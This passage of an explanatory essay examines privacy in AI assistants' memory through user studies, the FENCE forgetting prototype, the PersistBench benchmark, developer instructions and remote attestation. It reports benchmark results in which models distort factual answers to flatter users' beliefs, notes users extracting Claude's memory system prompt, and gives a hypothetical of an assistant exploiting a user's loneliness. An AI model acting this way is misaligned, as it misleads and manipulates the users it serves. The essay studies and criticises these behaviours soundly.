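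Even so, 116 participants said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them speak more honestly. This is good if the company deletes what it says it deletes, but if it doesn't, a delete button leads people to reveal things they would otherwise have withheld. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which people with more control over their data may take more risks with it.

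Some controls also drew participants' attention to risks. The opt-out from training made some realize that a company might train on their chats, and the choice between private and shareable chats made others fear clicking the wrong button. The participants were reacting to imaginary products, and all of them already confided in chatbots. The sample did not include people who avoid chatbots because they feel watched, and who might respond differently to deletion.

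### What should an assistant forget?

To delete something an assistant has saved, users have to notice it and then find it. A temporary chat avoids this, but users have to choose it before they start. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that would apply without such effort. They asked 146 Americans about times they had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The participants described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories.

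Some categories are familiar from privacy law, such as health, finances, sexual information and political or religious beliefs. Others are not, including emotionally vulnerable moments, a negative view of oneself, and conflicts with friends or colleagues. The same subject can be harmless in one form and sensitive in another. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job.

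The categories show what a rule might need to cover, but not how often people want assistants to forget each kind of thing. Everyone in the survey had already wanted an assistant to forget something, and some reported more than one incident.

Xu and colleagues then built a prototype called FENCE that applies the categories automatically. All 15 are protected by default, and users can change the selection. If FENCE detects a protected subject, the assistant still answers, but nothing from that conversation enters its memory, and the conversation disappears after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. The woman with the syphilis question would get her answer without remembering to open a temporary chat.

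Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page with the same made-up scenario. They found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy, and said they understood better what it would remember. But their trust is only partly a guide to their safety, because Xu and colleagues deliberately left out training, access by a company's employees and breaches of its servers. The prototype also uses Google's Gemini to write the replies, so the text still goes to Google.

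A filter of this kind first has to recognize a sensitive subject, as does the system that keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's health conversations. The prototype does this on the user's computer, which limits who learns the result. A company that ran the filter on its own servers would need to delete the filter's label along with the conversation, or it would have a record of which users had asked about which sensitive subjects.

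The filter is also rather blunt, because it excludes whole conversations. If someone mentions her diabetes while planning a week of meals, the assistant forgets the meals she liked as well as the illness. She can lift the protection for that chat, but then she has to manage the assistant's memory by hand again.

### Memories in the wrong place

An assistant that remembers things about its user can still leave those memories out of answers where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 language models do this. Each test consisted of a list of memories about an invented user, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 of the tests, a good answer required ignoring memories from another part of the user's life. Another 200 tested whether a model would distort a factual answer to fit the user's beliefs or identity, which is known as sycophancy.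 In the last 100, a memory was useful for answering the question, so a model couldn't do well just by ignoring everything.

The median model failed 53% of the tests with irrelevant memories and about 98% of the tests for sycophancy. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail. Each model also answered three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. If the three answers were independent, a model that misused a memory 22% of the time would fail about 53% of the tests. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often assistants misuse memories in everyday conversations.

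The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest assistants, but the differences between them are more informative. On irrelevant memories, GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the tests, while one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 failed 91%. GPT-4o failed 13%, but it also failed 53% of the tests in which it should have used a memory, so it seems to have held back partly by neglecting memories in general. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the tests with irrelevant memories and 2% of those in which it should have used one, so a model can learn to ignore irrelevant memories and still use relevant ones.

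Stricter selection of memories shows the trade-off more clearly. One common method represents the meaning of the question and of each memory as lists of numbers, and gives the model only the memories whose numbers are similar enough to the question's. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0 to 60%, failures with irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures on the useful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had almost stopped remembering. Using a second language model to choose the memories cut failures with irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures on the useful ones only from 19% to 27%, but it hardly affected sycophancy.

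Irrelevant memories matter most for perceived surveillance. A user who asks about a rash and gets an answer that refers to her school days learns that the assistant is considering much more of her life than her question requires. That may unsettle her more than a relevant memory would, though PersistBench didn't test users' reactions. The benchmark also judges only what a model writes, so a model might improve its score by using irrelevant memories more subtly. Its users would then feel less watched, even though the model was no more restrained.

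### What developers tell their assistants

Much of an assistant's behaviour with memories depends on written instructions. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has treated deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. An assistant would break that rule by pretending not to remember a user's illness, but not by leaving the illness unmentioned when giving a recipe. The 2025 versions deal with privacy mainly in terms of requests for information about other people, so they offer less guidance on what the assistant may conclude about the user.

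Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It gives a general test for manipulation rather than a list of forbidden inferences. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that guessed a user was lonely and used that to keep her talking would fail this test. One that chose cheaper presents without telling her would probably pass, because it could easily explain the choice.

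The system prompt, the text that a company places before each conversation, can be more specific. In late 2025 users posted memory instructions extracted from Claude. The instructions told Claude to mention sensitive traits, such as health conditions or sexual orientation, only if a good answer required them or the user asked. They also told Claude to draw on memories as a colleague would, without announcing that it was looking anything up, unless the user asked what it remembered.

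The instruction about sensitive traits asks for real restraint, as long as Claude also keeps the traits it doesn't mention from influencing its answers. The instruction to sound like a colleague is harder to assess. It makes conversation smoother, and Claude can still admit what it remembers if asked, but a user won't think to ask unless she suspects that a memory affected an answer. A small mark on every answer that used a memory would let her check without interrupting the conversation, though some users would feel more watched when they saw it.

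Giving a model instructions also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several instructions on five models. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful personalization. An automated method that rewrote the instructions based on the models' mistakes achieved a better compromise. Its version told the models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

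### Promises that outsiders can check

A user can't tell from an answer whether a company has kept its promises about her data, so some companies have built systems that let outsiders check part of what happens to it. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple says that the servers delete the data after answering and that its staff can't read it. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Confer, an assistant from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, encrypts chats so that its operator can't read them.

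These systems rely on a method called remote attestation. Apple publishes the software that its servers run so that researchers can look for ways it might keep or leak data. Before a phone sends a request, the server's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The phone compares this with the public record and sends nothing if they don't match. Apple could still change the software, but it would have to publish the new version, and someone might notice the change.

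In republican terms, this is a real check on the company's power, because the company would have trouble breaking its promise in secret. But researchers may overlook a flaw, and people with physical access to a server have sometimes defeated this kind of hardware. The check also covers only the software the company submits to it, so an assistant could process a question in a sealed server and then save a summary somewhere else.

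Ordinary users can't do this checking. To someone with a syphilis question, a verified system and a dishonest one both look like an app that calls itself private. She has to trust the researchers, as the owner of an Alexa speaker has to trust its mute button. Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing results instead of mechanisms, such as "Your conversations never leave your device" instead of "local-only processing". That would probably help people understand the claim, but they would still have to decide whether to believe it. Stronger technical protection may therefore greatly limit the company's power without, at first, doing much to reduce users' fear.

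### What holding back costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of continuity. A person who uses an assistant during months of grief has to tell it about the death again if it forgets, and she may find that painful as well as tedious. Some forgotten details matter for safety. An assistant that no longer has a record of her penicillin allergy can't warn her when she asks about an antibiotic, unless she thinks to mention it.

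Answers also become less personal, though how much this matters depends on the question. Someone planning a diet benefits from an assistant that knows her illnesses and tastes. The answer about syphilis tests depends mainly on how long ago the encounter was, which the user can state in one sentence. A company could turn off memory for questions like that without making the answers much worse, and keep it for users who want help with a long project.

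The hardest drawback to weigh is the risk to other people. OpenAI's reviewers look at a user's earlier behaviour when they decide whether a threat is serious, and the Florida analyst's threats developed over two months. A company that deletes each chat after a day would see only his latest outburst. One that can't read chats at all could not report him, and would have trouble noticing that someone it had banned for planning violence had come back, particularly if people could use the assistant without an account.

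A company could try to keep some of this protection by running a narrow check inside a sealed server, which would release a conversation only if it met a published standard for threats of violence. Researchers could confirm that the check looked for nothing else. The company would see far less than it does now, and most users would have less reason to worry. But the check would miss some dangerous people whom a human reviewer with their full history would have caught. A government could also later demand that the check look for other things, and the woman in Texas would have to wonder whether abortion was one of them.
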